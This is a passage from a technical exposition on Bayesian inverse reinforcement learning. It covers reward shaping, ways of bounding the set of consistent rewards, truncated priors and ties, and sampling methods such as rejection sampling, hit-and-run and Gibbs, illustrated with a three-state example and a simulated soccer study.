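In these coordinates, potential shaping changes V but not A. It assigns a number v(s), the potential, to each state and adds v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s') to every reward. In the expected return, all the discounted potentials cancel except the first, so every policy's expected return from s rises by exactly v(s) and comparisons between policies don't change. Poiani and colleagues interpret the V part of the formula this way.

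For example, suppose B has a potential of 4 in the three-state example and the other states have 0. The reward for going from A to B falls by 2, and the reward for each step spent at B rises by 2. The extra rewards at B are worth 4 on arrival, or 2 when discounted back to A, which exactly offsets the lower reward for getting there. The agent's choices in this environment therefore can't show whether the extra rewards are present.

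The same change can matter in another environment. Suppose the road to B becomes unreliable and leaves the agent at C half the time. The agent still loses the extra 2, but the extra reward it receives in return now averages only 1, so going to B is worth 1 less than it would be without the shaping. An observer who ignores V because the expert's behaviour doesn't depend on it is assuming that V won't matter in the new environment either.

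Making rewards depend only on the state removes much of this freedom, because shaping must then add the same amount for every action in a state. In the three-state example, this forces the potentials of A, B and C to be equal, so shaping can only add a constant. Setting r(A) = 0 was therefore enough to remove it.

The coordinates also identify every degenerate reward, meaning one that makes all policies optimal. This happens exactly when every advantage is zero, which leaves r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') for some V. Constant rewards, including zero, have this form, but so does the reward that is −2 for going to B, 2 for each step there and zero elsewhere. With 10 states and 4 actions, the degenerate rewards fill a 10-dimensional subspace of the 40-dimensional space, so checking whether a reward is constant would miss nearly all of them.

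### Ways of bounding the cone

A uniform distribution cannot cover an infinite region, because no constant density over it integrates to 1. Worst-case comparisons also fail. Suppose the road to B closes and an agent at A can stay or go to C. Staying loses k if b = c = k, while going to C loses k if b = k and c = −k. Both rewards are valid however large k is, so the possible loss from either choice has no limit and the observer cannot compare their worst cases. Lazzati and Metelli construct an environment where the possible loss is unlimited for every policy, including those that randomise.

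Sometimes the observer knows something that sets the scale. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* lets the observer use the knowledge that a particular policy earns more or less than some threshold, which adds another linear inequality. This may not be enough to bound the region. In the three-state example, learning that the expert's return from A is exactly 1 would fix b = 1, but c could still be any number up to 1, with no lower limit. Usually the observer has to impose a bound.

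**A box on the rewards.** The usual choice is to give every reward the same lower and upper limit. Komanduru and Honorio quote Ng and Russell's linear program with limits of −R_max and R_max, Lazzati and colleagues use −1 and 1, and Poiani and colleagues use 0 and 1. The limits are linear and easy to explain, and any finite reward fits after rescaling. However, the box extends further in some directions than in others. With limits of −1 and 1, the edge of the box is a distance of 1 from the origin along an axis and √n towards a corner, where n is the number of rewards. With 40 rewards, the corners are more than six times as far away.

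The box also makes the range of possible V depend on A. In an environment with one state and two actions, suppose each reward must lie between −1 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, they can take any value in that range. If they differ by 2, one must be 1 and the other −1, so only one V is possible. Small differences between the rewards therefore take up more of the box than large ones.

The region of rewards that make a policy optimal also varies in size from policy to policy. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second, which has two actions and which it can never leave. As the discount factor approaches 1, only the reward the agent collects in the long run matters. Staying is best if its reward exceeds both of those available in the second state, which is true in a third of the box of possible rewards. Two policies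 that stay, differing only in what they would do in the second state, split this third equally, so each gets 1/6 of the box. The two policies that leave get 1/3 each. A uniform prior over the box therefore makes each policy that leaves twice as likely to be optimal as each policy that stays.

Kim and colleagues restrict rewards to a simplex, where they are non-negative and sum to one, mainly to fix their scale. This excludes no pattern of preferences, because the observer can add a constant to any reward until no entry is negative and then divide by the total. In the three-state example, with rewards in the order A, B, C, the vector (0, 1, 0.2) becomes about (0, 0.83, 0.17), and (0, 1, −5) becomes about (0.45, 0.55, 0). In the second vector, B still exceeds C by six times as much as it exceeds A.

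Normalizing rewards onto the simplex removes the absolute size of these differences. Many rewards on the simplex still express the same preferences, because adding a larger constant before dividing by the total gives a flatter version of them. Rewards also become small in large environments. Kim and colleagues note that the average reward is one divided by the number of state–action pairs, which would be 1/1,280 on the earlier grid of 256 states and five actions. A tolerance for mistakes has to be scaled to match.

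Fixing one state's reward, for example by setting r(A) = 0, removes the freedom to add the same constant to every reward without ruling out any preferences. The other rewards are still unbounded, so the observer must also restrict them to a box, and the result then depends on which state was fixed. With r(A) = 0 and the others between −1 and 1, going to B is optimal in 3/8 of the box. With r(B) = 0 instead, it is optimal only when r(A) and r(C) are both zero or less, which is 1/4 of the box.

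For state–action rewards, fixing a single entry removes only one of the S dimensions of shaping. The observer could remove them all by setting V = 0 in every state, which gives the expert's actions a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 0 or less. This loses nothing in the original environment, but in a new one it rules out possibilities such as the journey to B with negative rewards on the way and positive rewards on arrival.

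**Limits on V and A.** The observer can bound the new coordinates directly, with each value between −C₁ and C₁ and each advantage between −C₂ and 0. The region is then a box in (V, A), so the range of one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. Lazzati and Metelli also multiply C₁ by |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/S). This cancels the volume factor, so every deterministic policy gets the same volume of rewards. In the three-state example, the limit on values is 2C₁ for an expert who stays and about 1.59C₁ for one who goes to B.

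However, these limits depend on the environment and the policy, and it is harder to say what they mean for any single reward. Lazzati and Metelli also warn that the volumes may be unequal in a different environment. Their set is meant to contain the whole box from −1 to 1, and they state that C₁ and C₂ of at least (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) guarantee this. That value is too small for C₂, which limits the advantages. With γ = 0.5, it is 3. Suppose going to B and being there each give a reward of 1, while going to C and being there each give −1. The two choices then have returns of 2 and −2, so going to C has an advantage of −4, which exceeds the limit in size. Setting C₂ to 2/(1 − γ) is enough, because no reward in the box can give a return larger than 1/(1 − γ) in size.

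The table gives the share of the bounded set in which each choice at A is optimal. The first four rows use state rewards and the last uses state–action rewards.

| Bound | Go to B | Stay | Go to C | Degenerate rewards inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards from −1 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | every constant from −1 to 1 |
| r(A) = 0, others from −1 to 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | zero |
| r(B) = 0, others from −1 to 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | zero |
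| Simplex | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 in every state |
| Limits on V and A, adjusted for volume | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | all with A = 0 and V within its limit |

None of these bounds removes the degenerate rewards. Zhu and colleagues point out that their bounded set still contains every constant vector, so they add a criterion for choosing among its members. In the simplex, the constant reward is at the centre, where the regions of all policies meet.

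A random draw will almost never produce an exactly degenerate reward, but an optimiser can return one, and the rewards close to a tie have positive volume. With r(A) = 0 and the box from −1 to 1, B's reward exceeds the higher of the other two by less than 0.1 in 13% of the expert's region. An observer who wants to exclude such rewards has to require a minimum margin.

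## Choosing a prior and cutting it off at the boundary

Once the region has limits, the observer can spread probability over it. Let p(r) be the prior density and Ω the optimality region of the observed policy π. With the hard likelihood, Bayes' rule gives

p(r | π) = p(r) / Z inside Ω and 0 outside, where Z = ∫_Ω p(r) dr

Qiao and Beling used this truncated prior for rewards that depend only on the state. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) extended it to rewards that also depend on the action. Both papers use Gaussian priors for ease of computation, but the formula holds for any density that gives the region a positive probability.

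In the three-state example, with r(A) fixed at 0 and b and c uniform between −1 and 1, the prior density is 1/4 everywhere in the box. The wedge fills 3/8 of the box, so Z = 3/8, and the posterior density is (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3 throughout the wedge. Seeing the expert go to B lowers the probability that c is positive from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the probability that b exceeds 0.5 from 1/4 to 7/12.

### The probability of the policy itself

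Z is the probability that a reward drawn from the prior makes the expert's policy optimal. Ties aside, it is also the probability the observer assigned to this policy before seeing it, because any prior over rewards implies a prior over policies, whether or not the observer thought about it. In the example, the implied prior gives probability 3/8 to going to B, 1/4 to staying and 3/8 to going to C, which are the shares of the box in the earlier table.

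Z cancels when the observer compares two rewards, but it matters when the observer compares two priors. Suppose the observer isn't sure whether C is an ordinary place, with c uniform between −1 and 1, or a hazard, with c uniform between −1 and 0. If C is ordinary, the expert goes to B with probability 3/8. If C is a hazard, the expert goes to B whenever b is positive, which has probability 1/2. An observer who started at even odds and saw the expert go to B should assign probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 3/8) = 4/7 to C being a hazard.

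### Ties

The hard likelihood overstates the probability of the expert's choice when several policies are optimal, as they are under the zero reward. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, correct this by assuming that an agent with several optimal policies picks one uniformly at random. If K(r) policies are optimal under r, each has a likelihood of 1/K(r), and the posterior is proportional to p(r)/K(r) inside the region.

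The seven candidate pairs from the start each have prior probability 1/7. With the correction, the zero reward has a likelihood of 1/3, and the pair (1, 1), which ties B with C, has a likelihood of 1/2. The posterior probabilities are then 2/23 for the zero reward, 3/23 for (1, 1) and 6/23 for each of the three pairs that make B strictly best. Without the correction, each of these five pairs has a posterior probability of 1/5.

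(Lin and colleagues study games, where the counting is harder. They write that the number of solutions is countable when there is more than one, but a player who has two equally good strategies in a zero-sum game can also mix them in any proportion. They go on to assume a unique solution, so this doesn't affect their experiment. For a single agent, K(r) can count deterministic policies, and there are finitely many of those.)

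With a continuous prior and a separate reward for every state and action, the correction makes no difference. Suppose that π and some other deterministic policy are both optimal under r. The other policy takes a different action in at least one state, and that action must have an advantage of exactly zero, since a negative advantage would lower the policy's value there. This fixes one of the value and advantage coordinates at zero, so the rewards that satisfy the condition lie on a flat face of the region, which has no volume. There are finitely many actions and policies, and therefore finitely many such faces, so together they also have no volume. Any prior with a density gives them probability zero.

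The proof requires that the prior have a density and that rewards be unrestricted. Many observers would rather assume that most states have no reward, and such a prior gives ties a nonzero probability. Suppose that b and c are each exactly 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. The zero reward then has a prior probability of 25%. After the expert goes to B, the plain hard likelihood raises this to 8/19, or 42%, as if the move were evidence that the expert doesn't care. With the 1/K(r) correction, it falls to 8/35, or 23%.

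Restricting rewards to depend only on the state can leave the truncated prior undefined. If an expert always switches between two states, only equal rewards make that policy optimal. Every prior with a density gives equal rewards probability zero, so Z is 0 and the truncated prior doesn't exist. The observer would have to put some probability on exact equality, allow rewards to depend on actions, or allow the expert to make mistakes. Two actions that lead to the same state also tie under every reward, but this is harmless because it divides all the likelihoods by the same number, which cancels.

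### Nothing more to learn inside the region

Ties aside, the expert's behaviour does not change the prior relative odds of the surviving rewards, just as it did not for the list of seven pairs. Watching the same policy again changes nothing, because the policy already had probability 1 under every surviving reward.

Econometricians call this situation partial identification, because even unlimited data would only narrow a parameter down to a set of values. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) points out that Bayesian analysis is still possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is 1. However, for some quantities the posterior distribution is the same as the prior.

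In the three-state example, one such quantity is the scale of the rewards, measured by the larger of |b| and |c|. Under the uniform prior on the box, it exceeds 0.5 with probability 3/4. That probability stays the same after the expert goes to B, because the wedge takes up 3/8 of every square centred on the origin. The probabilities for b and c changed only because the wedge rules out some directions.

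Poirier also warns that an improper prior can lead to an improper posterior, as a flat density over the whole plane does here.

The region and the posterior also serve different purposes. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) study models in which the data determine some quantities, and these only bound the parameter of interest. Here the policy would be the quantity the data determine. Moon and Schorfheide show that in large samples, a Bayesian highest-density set leaves out part of the estimated set of possible parameters, whereas a frequentist confidence set extends beyond the estimated set's edges to allow for sampling error.

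For example, if b and c have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then after the expert goes to B, the smallest set with 95% posterior probability is the part of the wedge within 2.45 of the origin. The pair (3, 0) is outside this set only because of the prior, since B is clearly the best choice under that pair. An observer who wants to report which rewards are consistent with the behaviour should report the whole wedge, and can add the credible set to show which of those rewards are plausible under the prior.

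Noisy data give much the same result. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* considers a parameter that the data bound only through inequalities between averages. As the sample grows, the posterior vanishes exponentially fast at any fixed distance outside the permitted region. If the region has an interior, the posterior there stays above a positive constant, so more data sharpen the boundary but don't shrink the posterior to a point.

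### A uniform prior favours some policies

The data never correct the weights inside the region, so the observer has reason to question how they were chosen. Even a uniform distribution, which seems to assume little, made staying less likely than either move in the three-state example, unless r(A) was uniform too.

With r(A) fixed at 0, staying is best only if b and c are both negative, which has probability 1/4. If r(A) is instead drawn independently from the same distribution as b and c, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so staying is best with probability 1/3. The ratio between these probabilities grows with the number of destinations. If the agent at A could go to any of ten other places, staying would be best with probability 1/1,024 with r(A) fixed at 0, and 1/11 with r(A) drawn as well.

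Setting r(A) = 0 doesn't change the expert's preferences, but it is a mistake to do this first and then choose a new uniform prior over the remaining rewards, b and c. If the three original rewards are independent, subtracting r(A) from each gives b and c a correlation of 0.5, because both differences include the same subtracted term. A prior that treats b and c as independent omits this correlation.

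For example, suppose b and c are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. Staying then has probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), and the other two policies split the rest equally.

| Correlation of b and c | Go to B | Stay | Go to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

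All four priors agree about b alone and about c alone, yet the probability of staying ranges from 17% to 43%.

The problem also arises without fixing one reward at zero. Lazzati and Metelli's two-state example already showed it with a separate reward for every state–action pair. They prove the same for state rewards, using the expert who always switches. In that environment, the two policies that go to one state and stay there have probability 1/2 each, and the other two have probability zero.

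They also show that the bias averages out across environments. If the transition probabilities are themselves uniformly random, every deterministic policy has the same expected volume. To prove this, they take any two policies and any environment, and build a second, equally likely environment in which the effects of the two policies' actions are swapped. This swaps the policies' volumes too. So the uniform box favors some policies over others only because of the layout of a particular environment, but an observer usually has just one environment to work with.

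### A prior with equal volume for every policy

Lazzati and Metelli's remedy is a uniform density over a set of rewards defined by limits on V and A. If π is the optimal policy for a reward in the set, the values of π lie between −C₁k_π and C₁k_π, and its advantages lie between −C₂ and 0. Here k_π = |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/S), S is the number of states, and C₁ and C₂ are the same for all policies.

The proof that every policy gets the same volume is short. Take one policy π and ignore ties, which have no volume. The rewards in the set that make π optimal correspond one to one to the points of a box in the coordinates V and A. This box has S sides of length 2C₁k_π, one for each state's value. It also has S(A − 1) sides of length C₂, one for each action that the policy passes over, where A in the exponent is the number of actions. Its volume is

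(2C₁k_π)^S × C₂^(S(A−1))

Converting from V and A to rewards multiplies volumes by |det(I − γP_π)|. By the definition of k_π, this factor is k_π^(−S). It cancels the k_π^S in the volume of the box and leaves

(2C₁)^S × C₂^(S(A−1))

Nothing in this expression depends on π. There are A^S deterministic policies, so each has probability 1/A^S.

In the three-state example with a reward for each action, the determinant for staying is half the determinant for going to B or C. Without k_π, the probabilities of going to B, staying and going to C would therefore be 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The factor k_π^S is 8 for staying and 4 for the others, which makes the three probabilities equal.

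The remedy requires a separate reward for each state-action pair. If rewards depend only on the state, the always-switching expert has probability zero under any density.

Equal volume also makes the set include less plausible rewards. With γ = 0.9, Lazzati and Metelli's theorem requires constants of at least 19, although they describe their set as close in size to the box from −1 to 1. Consider two states in which the expert always stays put. Here k_π = 10, so values can range from −190 to 190. If one state is worth 190 and the other −190, staying in the good state earns 19 a step. Staying is still optimal when the reward for moving to the bad state is almost 190 + 0.9 × 190 = 361, which few observers would consider typical.

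Whether equal weight on policies is neutral depends on whether the observer counts policies or visible behaviours. In Lazzati and Metelli's two-state example, an agent that starts in the first state can stay there, leave and always take the first action in the second state, or leave and always take the second action there. As γ approaches 1, the uniform box gives each of these behaviours a probability of 1/3. The equal-volume prior gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because two of the four policies stay and differ only in what they would do in the second state, which they never reach. An observer who cares about visible behaviour could reasonably call the uniform box neutral and the equal-volume prior biased.

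### Can a prior depend on the environment?

A prior should express what the observer believes about the expert's wants. The equal-volume prior is built from the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so if the expert is a driver, closing a road changes the prior. But a road closure seems to be no reason to change one's beliefs about what the driver likes.

Lazzati and Metelli anticipate the objection. They reply that they don't assume the expert's reward was drawn from this distribution. They use it as a mathematical tool for averaging over the possible rewards, which avoids relying on a single lucky guess or preparing only for the worst case, and which gives every relevant policy equal weight. (It also makes the average reward easy to write down, which will help when the observer has to choose a policy.)

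The reply is consistent, but if the prior isn't a belief, the posterior isn't one either, so an observer can't treat "c is positive with probability 1/3" as a reason to bet at those odds. Combining evidence from an expert acting in two environments also becomes awkward, because Bayes' rule requires the same prior for both, and a prior that is even-handed in the first may not be in the second.

Lazzati and Metelli prove this last point with a small example. In the first environment, state 1 has two actions, both of which keep the agent there, and state 2 has one action, which also keeps the agent in place. In the second environment, the second action in state 1 leads to state 2 instead. They build the equal-volume prior for the first environment with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, and let γ approach 1. In the second environment, the policy that stays in state 1 then has probability 1/3, and the policy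 that leaves has probability 2/3. The value of staying depends only on the first action's reward, which tends to be low because that action was the worse of the two in half of the prior for the first environment.

An observer who has no idea what the expert wants might accept these drawbacks, but one who knows something about the task can do better by putting that knowledge into the prior.

### What a well-informed prior is worth

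In their paper on zero-sum games, Lin and colleagues measured the value of prior knowledge in a simulated game of soccer. Two players, A and B, move on a grid of four rows and five columns. At each step, both simultaneously choose to move one square or stand still, and the player with the ball can also shoot. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. A player scores by carrying or shooting the ball into one of two goal squares at the opponent's end. The players' positions and which player has the ball give 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 states, and the discount factor is 0.9.

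The game is zero-sum, so whatever A gains, B loses. The observer assumes a minimax pair of policies instead of a best policy for one agent. In a minimax pair, neither player could do better while the other's policy stays the same. For a known pair, this again gives linear inequalities on the rewards, and the truncated prior works as before. The researchers computed both players' policies from the true rewards and gave the observer the full policies. The observer had to recover the rewards, including each player's chance of scoring with a shot from each square. The researchers used the MAP reward, the peak of a truncated Gaussian, as the estimate.

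They compared six priors, made by combining three means with two covariance matrices. The weak mean gives a player 0.8 points whenever they have the ball. The medium mean places the goal somewhere in the column at the opponent's end and assigns every shot a value of 0.5. The strong mean places the goal in the correct two squares but keeps the same value for every shot. The weak covariance treats all rewards as independent. The strong covariance encodes the facts that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands and that all actions other than shooting earn the same reward in a given state.

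The researchers measured the root-mean-square error in the estimated chances of scoring. They also had a new player, C, learn the rewards and play 10,000 rounds against B, who knew the true rewards. For these rounds they changed the probability that the ball changes hands to 0.4, so that C could not simply copy A. The table gives the share of rounds C won, leaving out rounds with no winner.

| Prior mean | Covariance | Error in scoring chances | C's wins |
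|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.454 | 0% |
| Medium | Weak | 0.217 | 37.6% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.206 | 37.6% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Medium | Strong | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.026 | 49.2% |

C won 49.95% of these rounds with the true rewards and 22.8% with random play. All three priors with the strong covariance therefore did about as well as the true rewards. The prior that was weak in both respects did worse than random play, perhaps because it rewards keeping the ball and gives C no reason to score.

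Lin and colleagues conclude that the covariance mattered more than the mean. The prior with a strong covariance and a weak mean had a third of the error of the prior with a strong mean and a weak covariance. This is probably because the observer learns nothing inside the region. Under an independent prior, an inequality that changes the estimate for one shot doesn't change the estimates for other shots unless they also appear in an inequality. Under the strong covariance, whatever the observer learns about a shot from one square carries over to every position of the opponent.

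The success rates in their comparison paper run from 1 in the goal squares to 0 in the far corners. A guess of 0.5 for every shot would have an error of about 0.31. Starting from that guess and treating the rewards as independent, the observer of the complete policies reduced the error to 0.22. The same observer, starting from the same guess but using the strong covariance, reduced it to 0.04.

The finding is weaker than it looks as a general rule about priors, though. The medium and strong means are the same for shots, so measuring error in shots could hardly distinguish them. A perfect mean would have helped more than any covariance, because the true rewards satisfy all the inequalities, so the prior's peak would have stayed at the true rewards after the cut. The strong covariance was correct because the researchers designed the game that way. They did not test a covariance that encoded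 confident but wrong beliefs, which an observer of real experts could easily hold.

The experiment also shows where the observer depends on the prior. When Lin and colleagues lowered the probability that the ball changes hands, the estimates of scoring chances got worse. When that probability was 0.2, a player could carry the ball past an opponent to the goal with a probability of at least about 0.41, so nobody shot from a square where the chance of scoring was 0.3 or 0.1. The players' choices then only loosely limited the value of those shots, and the estimates stayed close to the prior's values.

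## Computing the most probable reward, the average and samples

In the soccer experiment, Lin and colleagues reduced each truncated prior to the reward at its peak. An observer could instead take the average of the distribution or draw samples from it, and the results can differ greatly. With a standard normal prior on b and c in the three-state example, the peak is a reward that makes every policy optimal, while the average makes going to B clearly the best choice.

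### The most probable reward

To find the MAP reward (from "maximum a posteriori"), the observer doesn't need to know Z, because dividing the density by a constant doesn't move its peak. For a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, Qiao and Beling find it by solving a quadratic program:

minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ^(-1) (r − μ)

subject to (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) r ≥ 0 for every action a, and r_min ≤ r ≤ r_max

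The objective is half the squared distance from r to the prior mean, weighted so that deviations count less in directions where the prior variance is larger. The program returns the reward that minimizes this distance within the region. This reward is unique because the objective is strictly convex and the region is convex.

Suppose the observer in the three-state example expects B to be worth 0 and C to be worth 1, so the prior mean of (b, c) is (0, 1), and the covariance is the identity matrix. The expert goes to B. The point of the wedge closest to the prior mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the observer raises B and lowers C by equal amounts. If the observer were less sure about b, with a standard deviation of 2, the most probable reward would be (0.8, 0.8), because changing b would reduce the prior density less than changing c by the same amount. B and C tie in both cases. If the prior mean is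 (0, 0), the program returns (0, 0), and all three actions tie.

These ties are not specific to the example. The zero reward is always in the region, so the program returns it if the prior mean is zero, because the objective is 0 there and positive everywhere else. More generally, the program returns any prior mean that lies in the region. An observer whose prior mean was (1, 0.2) would get (1, 0.2) back and learn nothing from the expert's move.

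Now suppose the prior mean respects the limits r_min and r_max but lies outside the optimality region, and let r* be the solution. If every optimality inequality held strictly at r* (leaving aside those that read 0 ≥ 0), moving r* slightly straight towards the prior mean would reduce the distance without breaking any of them, so r* could not be the solution. At least one of these inequalities must therefore hold with equality. So when the prior mean is within the limits, the MAP reward either equals the prior mean or makes some other action exactly as good as the expert's.

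Qiao and Beling use strict inequalities, which exclude ties in theory but leave the program without a solution in these cases. With a prior mean of (0, 1), the pair (0.51, 0.49) is allowed, but (0.501, 0.499) is also allowed and is closer to the mean, and there is always another allowed pair that is closer still. In practice, a solver stops on the boundary or a tiny distance from it, so whether a planner can recover the expert's policy depends on the solver's tolerance.

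The peak can also be far from most of the probability. Under a standard normal prior on b and c, the peak of the truncated distribution is the origin, but only 0.5% of the probability is within 0.1 of it. With 40 independent standard normal rewards, the typical distance from the peak is about √40, or 6.3. Truncation doesn't change these distances, because it restricts only the direction of the reward vector. Under a uniform prior, every reward in the region is a MAP reward.

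### What the grid-world comparison measured

Qiao and Beling tested the quadratic program on grids where the agent tries to reach a goal square. The agent has five actions, and a move succeeds with probability 0.65, goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.15. Qiao and Beling compared the program with Ng and Russell's linear program and with their own Gaussian process model, which allows for noisy preferences. Given the expert's complete policy, each method found a reward whose optimal policy matched the expert's.

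They then measured how long a reinforcement learning algorithm took to find the best policy from each recovered reward. The table gives the average time in seconds over 50 simulations.

| Grid | Linear program | Quadratic program | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2.61 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| 20 × 20 | 20.05 | 15.75 | 9.32 |
| 30 × 30 | 75.12 | 64.30 | 35.11 |

Planning took 21% less time with the quadratic program's reward than with the linear program's on the two smaller grids, and 14% less on the largest. Qiao and Beling suggest that their methods shape the reward so that the agent gets useful feedback before it reaches the goal. This is plausible, since Ng and Russell's method favours rewards that are zero in most states. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed, because many learning algorithms stop when their estimates change by less than a fixed amount, and they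 reach that point sooner when the rewards are smaller.

These are planning times, so they don't show how long each method took to infer a reward or which reward was closest to the true one. All three methods reproduced the expert's policy, so that test doesn't distinguish them either. By the argument above, the quadratic program could have reproduced the policy reliably only if the prior mean already made the expert's policy optimal or the solver stopped slightly inside the boundary. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the MAP reward summarizes the posterior.

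### Requiring a margin

The observer can avoid ties by requiring the expert's action to beat the alternatives by a minimum margin. Suppose the prior mean is again (0, 1) and the margin is 0.2, so b − c ≥ 0.2. The closest point is then (0.6, 0.4), and a planner given this reward will go to B.

A margin also makes the most probable reward nonzero under the zero-mean prior. Suppose going to B must have an action value at least 0.2 higher than either alternative. Staying for one step is worth 0.5b, so this requires b ≥ 0.4 as well as b − c ≥ 0.2, and the program returns (0.4, 0). With a margin of 0.4 it returns (0.8, 0). The observer's choice of margin therefore sets the scale of the reward, which neither the expert's policy nor the prior mean determines.

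Inequalities that reduce to 0 ≥ 0 cannot have a margin, so the observer has to leave them unchanged. For the expert who always switches between two states, no state reward gives any margin, so the program has no solution.

Ng and Russell used the margin as the objective. In the convex form of Zhu and colleagues, each state's margin is the gap between the expected next-state value of the expert's action and that of the best alternative. The program maximises the sum of these margins minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, with every reward between −r_max and r_max. The λ term favours reward functions that are zero in many states.

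In the three-state example with r(A) = 0, the only gap that matters is at A. It is the smaller of b and 2(b − c), so the program maximises

min(b, 2b − 2c) − λ(|b| + |c|)

Lowering c below zero doesn't help, because b is already the smaller term when c = 0. Each unit of b adds 1 to the gap and λ to the penalty. With r_max = 1, the answer is (1, 0) if λ is between 0 and 1, and (0, 0) if λ is greater than 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold above which the program returns the zero reward. They recommend a λ just below this threshold, which gives the simplest useful reward, and find it by bisection. They repeatedly halve an interval of candidate values, lowering its upper end when the optimal value is zero and raising its lower end otherwise.

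Both (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0) make B the best choice, but they come from different assumptions. The reward (0.6, 0.4) preserves as much as possible of the observer's belief that C is valuable. In (1, 0), C is worth nothing because the penalty pushes values toward zero, and b is 1 because that is the limit.

### Rejection sampling

The observer needs samples, not just a single reward, to see how much the rewards in the region vary. The simplest method is to draw rewards from the prior and keep only those that satisfy all the inequalities. The rewards that remain are independent draws from the truncated prior. In the three-state example the observer keeps 3/8 of the draws, so a thousand samples take about 2,700 attempts.

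In general, the fraction kept is Z. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and every state–action pair has its own reward. The prior probabilities of the A^S deterministic policies then sum to 1, so the average Z over these policies is A^(−S). For 10 states and 4 actions, this is 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million.

At that rate, a thousand samples would need about a billion draws. Each check takes around 1,200 multiplications, so a desktop computer could finish in minutes. With 20 states, though, the same number of samples would need a million times as many draws. On the earlier grid with 256 states and five actions, the observer would almost certainly never accept a draw.

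The acceptance rate can be low even with few unknowns. In *Efficient sampling from a multivariate normal distribution*, Adams, Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues (2025) truncated a normal distribution over four variables with five arbitrary inequalities. Rejection sampling kept about one draw in 20,000. They still collected a million samples this way to check a faster method, and the means and covariances from the two methods agreed.

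### Moving through the region one line at a time

The faster methods start at a reward inside the region and take random steps that never leave it. Each point depends only on the one before, so the sequence is a Markov chain. The observer designs the steps so that, in the long run, the chain visits each part of the region in proportion to its posterior probability.

Hit-and-run does this as follows:

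1. From the current reward r, choose a direction u uniformly at random.
2. Consider the points r + tu on the line through r in that direction. Each inequality sets a lower or an upper limit on t. Together they leave an interval, because the region is convex.
3. Draw t from the prior restricted to that interval, and move to r + tu.

For a uniform prior, step 3 draws t uniformly from the interval. For a Gaussian prior, it draws t from a normal distribution truncated to the interval, whose mean and variance before truncation are −uᵀΣ^(-1)(r − μ)/(uᵀΣ^(-1)u) and 1/(uᵀΣ^(-1)u).

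Gibbs sampling changes one reward at a time, so it moves only along the axes. Suppose the chain in the three-state example is at (b, c) = (0.5, 0) and the next move changes c. The optimality conditions require c ≤ 0.5 and the box requires c ≥ −1, so c can be anything from −1 to 0.5. Under the uniform prior, the observer draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.4, and goes that fraction of the way along the interval, to c = −1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.4. The next move changes b, which can now be anything from 0 to 1.

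Under a standard normal prior without the box, c can be anything up to 0.5. A standard normal variable falls below 0.5 with probability 0.69. Multiplying this by the same random number, 0.4, gives 0.28. The observer then moves c to −0.59, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability 0.28.

*Simulation of truncated normal variables* (Robert, 2009) describes this procedure for any number of correlated normal variables and any convex region. The observer can compute the conditional means and variances of the variables still free to move at every step by inverting the covariance matrix once. Robert warns that the formula becomes inaccurate when the permitted interval is far out in the tail of the distribution. In that case, he draws proposals from an exponential distribution that starts at the limit and accepts or rejects each one. If the limit is three standard deviations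 above the mean, this method accepts 96% of proposals, whereas drawing from the normal distribution until a value exceeds the limit would accept about 0.1%.

Robert prefers plain rejection sampling when the region has a large prior probability and the observer needs only one draw. The Markov chain should do better for drawing many samples from a region with a small prior probability.

### Where to start, and which directions to use

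A chain needs a starting point that satisfies all the inequalities. Adams and colleagues find one with a linear program that adds a non-negative correction to each inequality and minimises their total. If the minimum is zero, the solution satisfies every inequality; otherwise, no point does.

This method can give a bad starting point for sampling rewards, because the zero reward is always a valid solution and the solver may return it. Zero is at the tip of the cone of valid rewards. In a narrow cone where c must lie between 0.9b and 1.1b, a line through the tip along either axis touches the region only at that point, so Gibbs sampling would stay there forever. Maximising the smallest non-trivial margin within the limits gives a starting point well inside the region, if the region has an interior.

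Gibbs sampling is also slow when the region is narrow and runs diagonally across the axes. Suppose the inequalities and limits confined b − c to between 0 and 0.01, while b and c could each range over a length of about 1. Each move could then change a reward by at most 0.01, and the chain would need roughly (1/0.01)² = 10,000 moves to wander from one end of the strip to the other. Hit-and-run is faster here because its random direction sometimes lies close to the diagonal.

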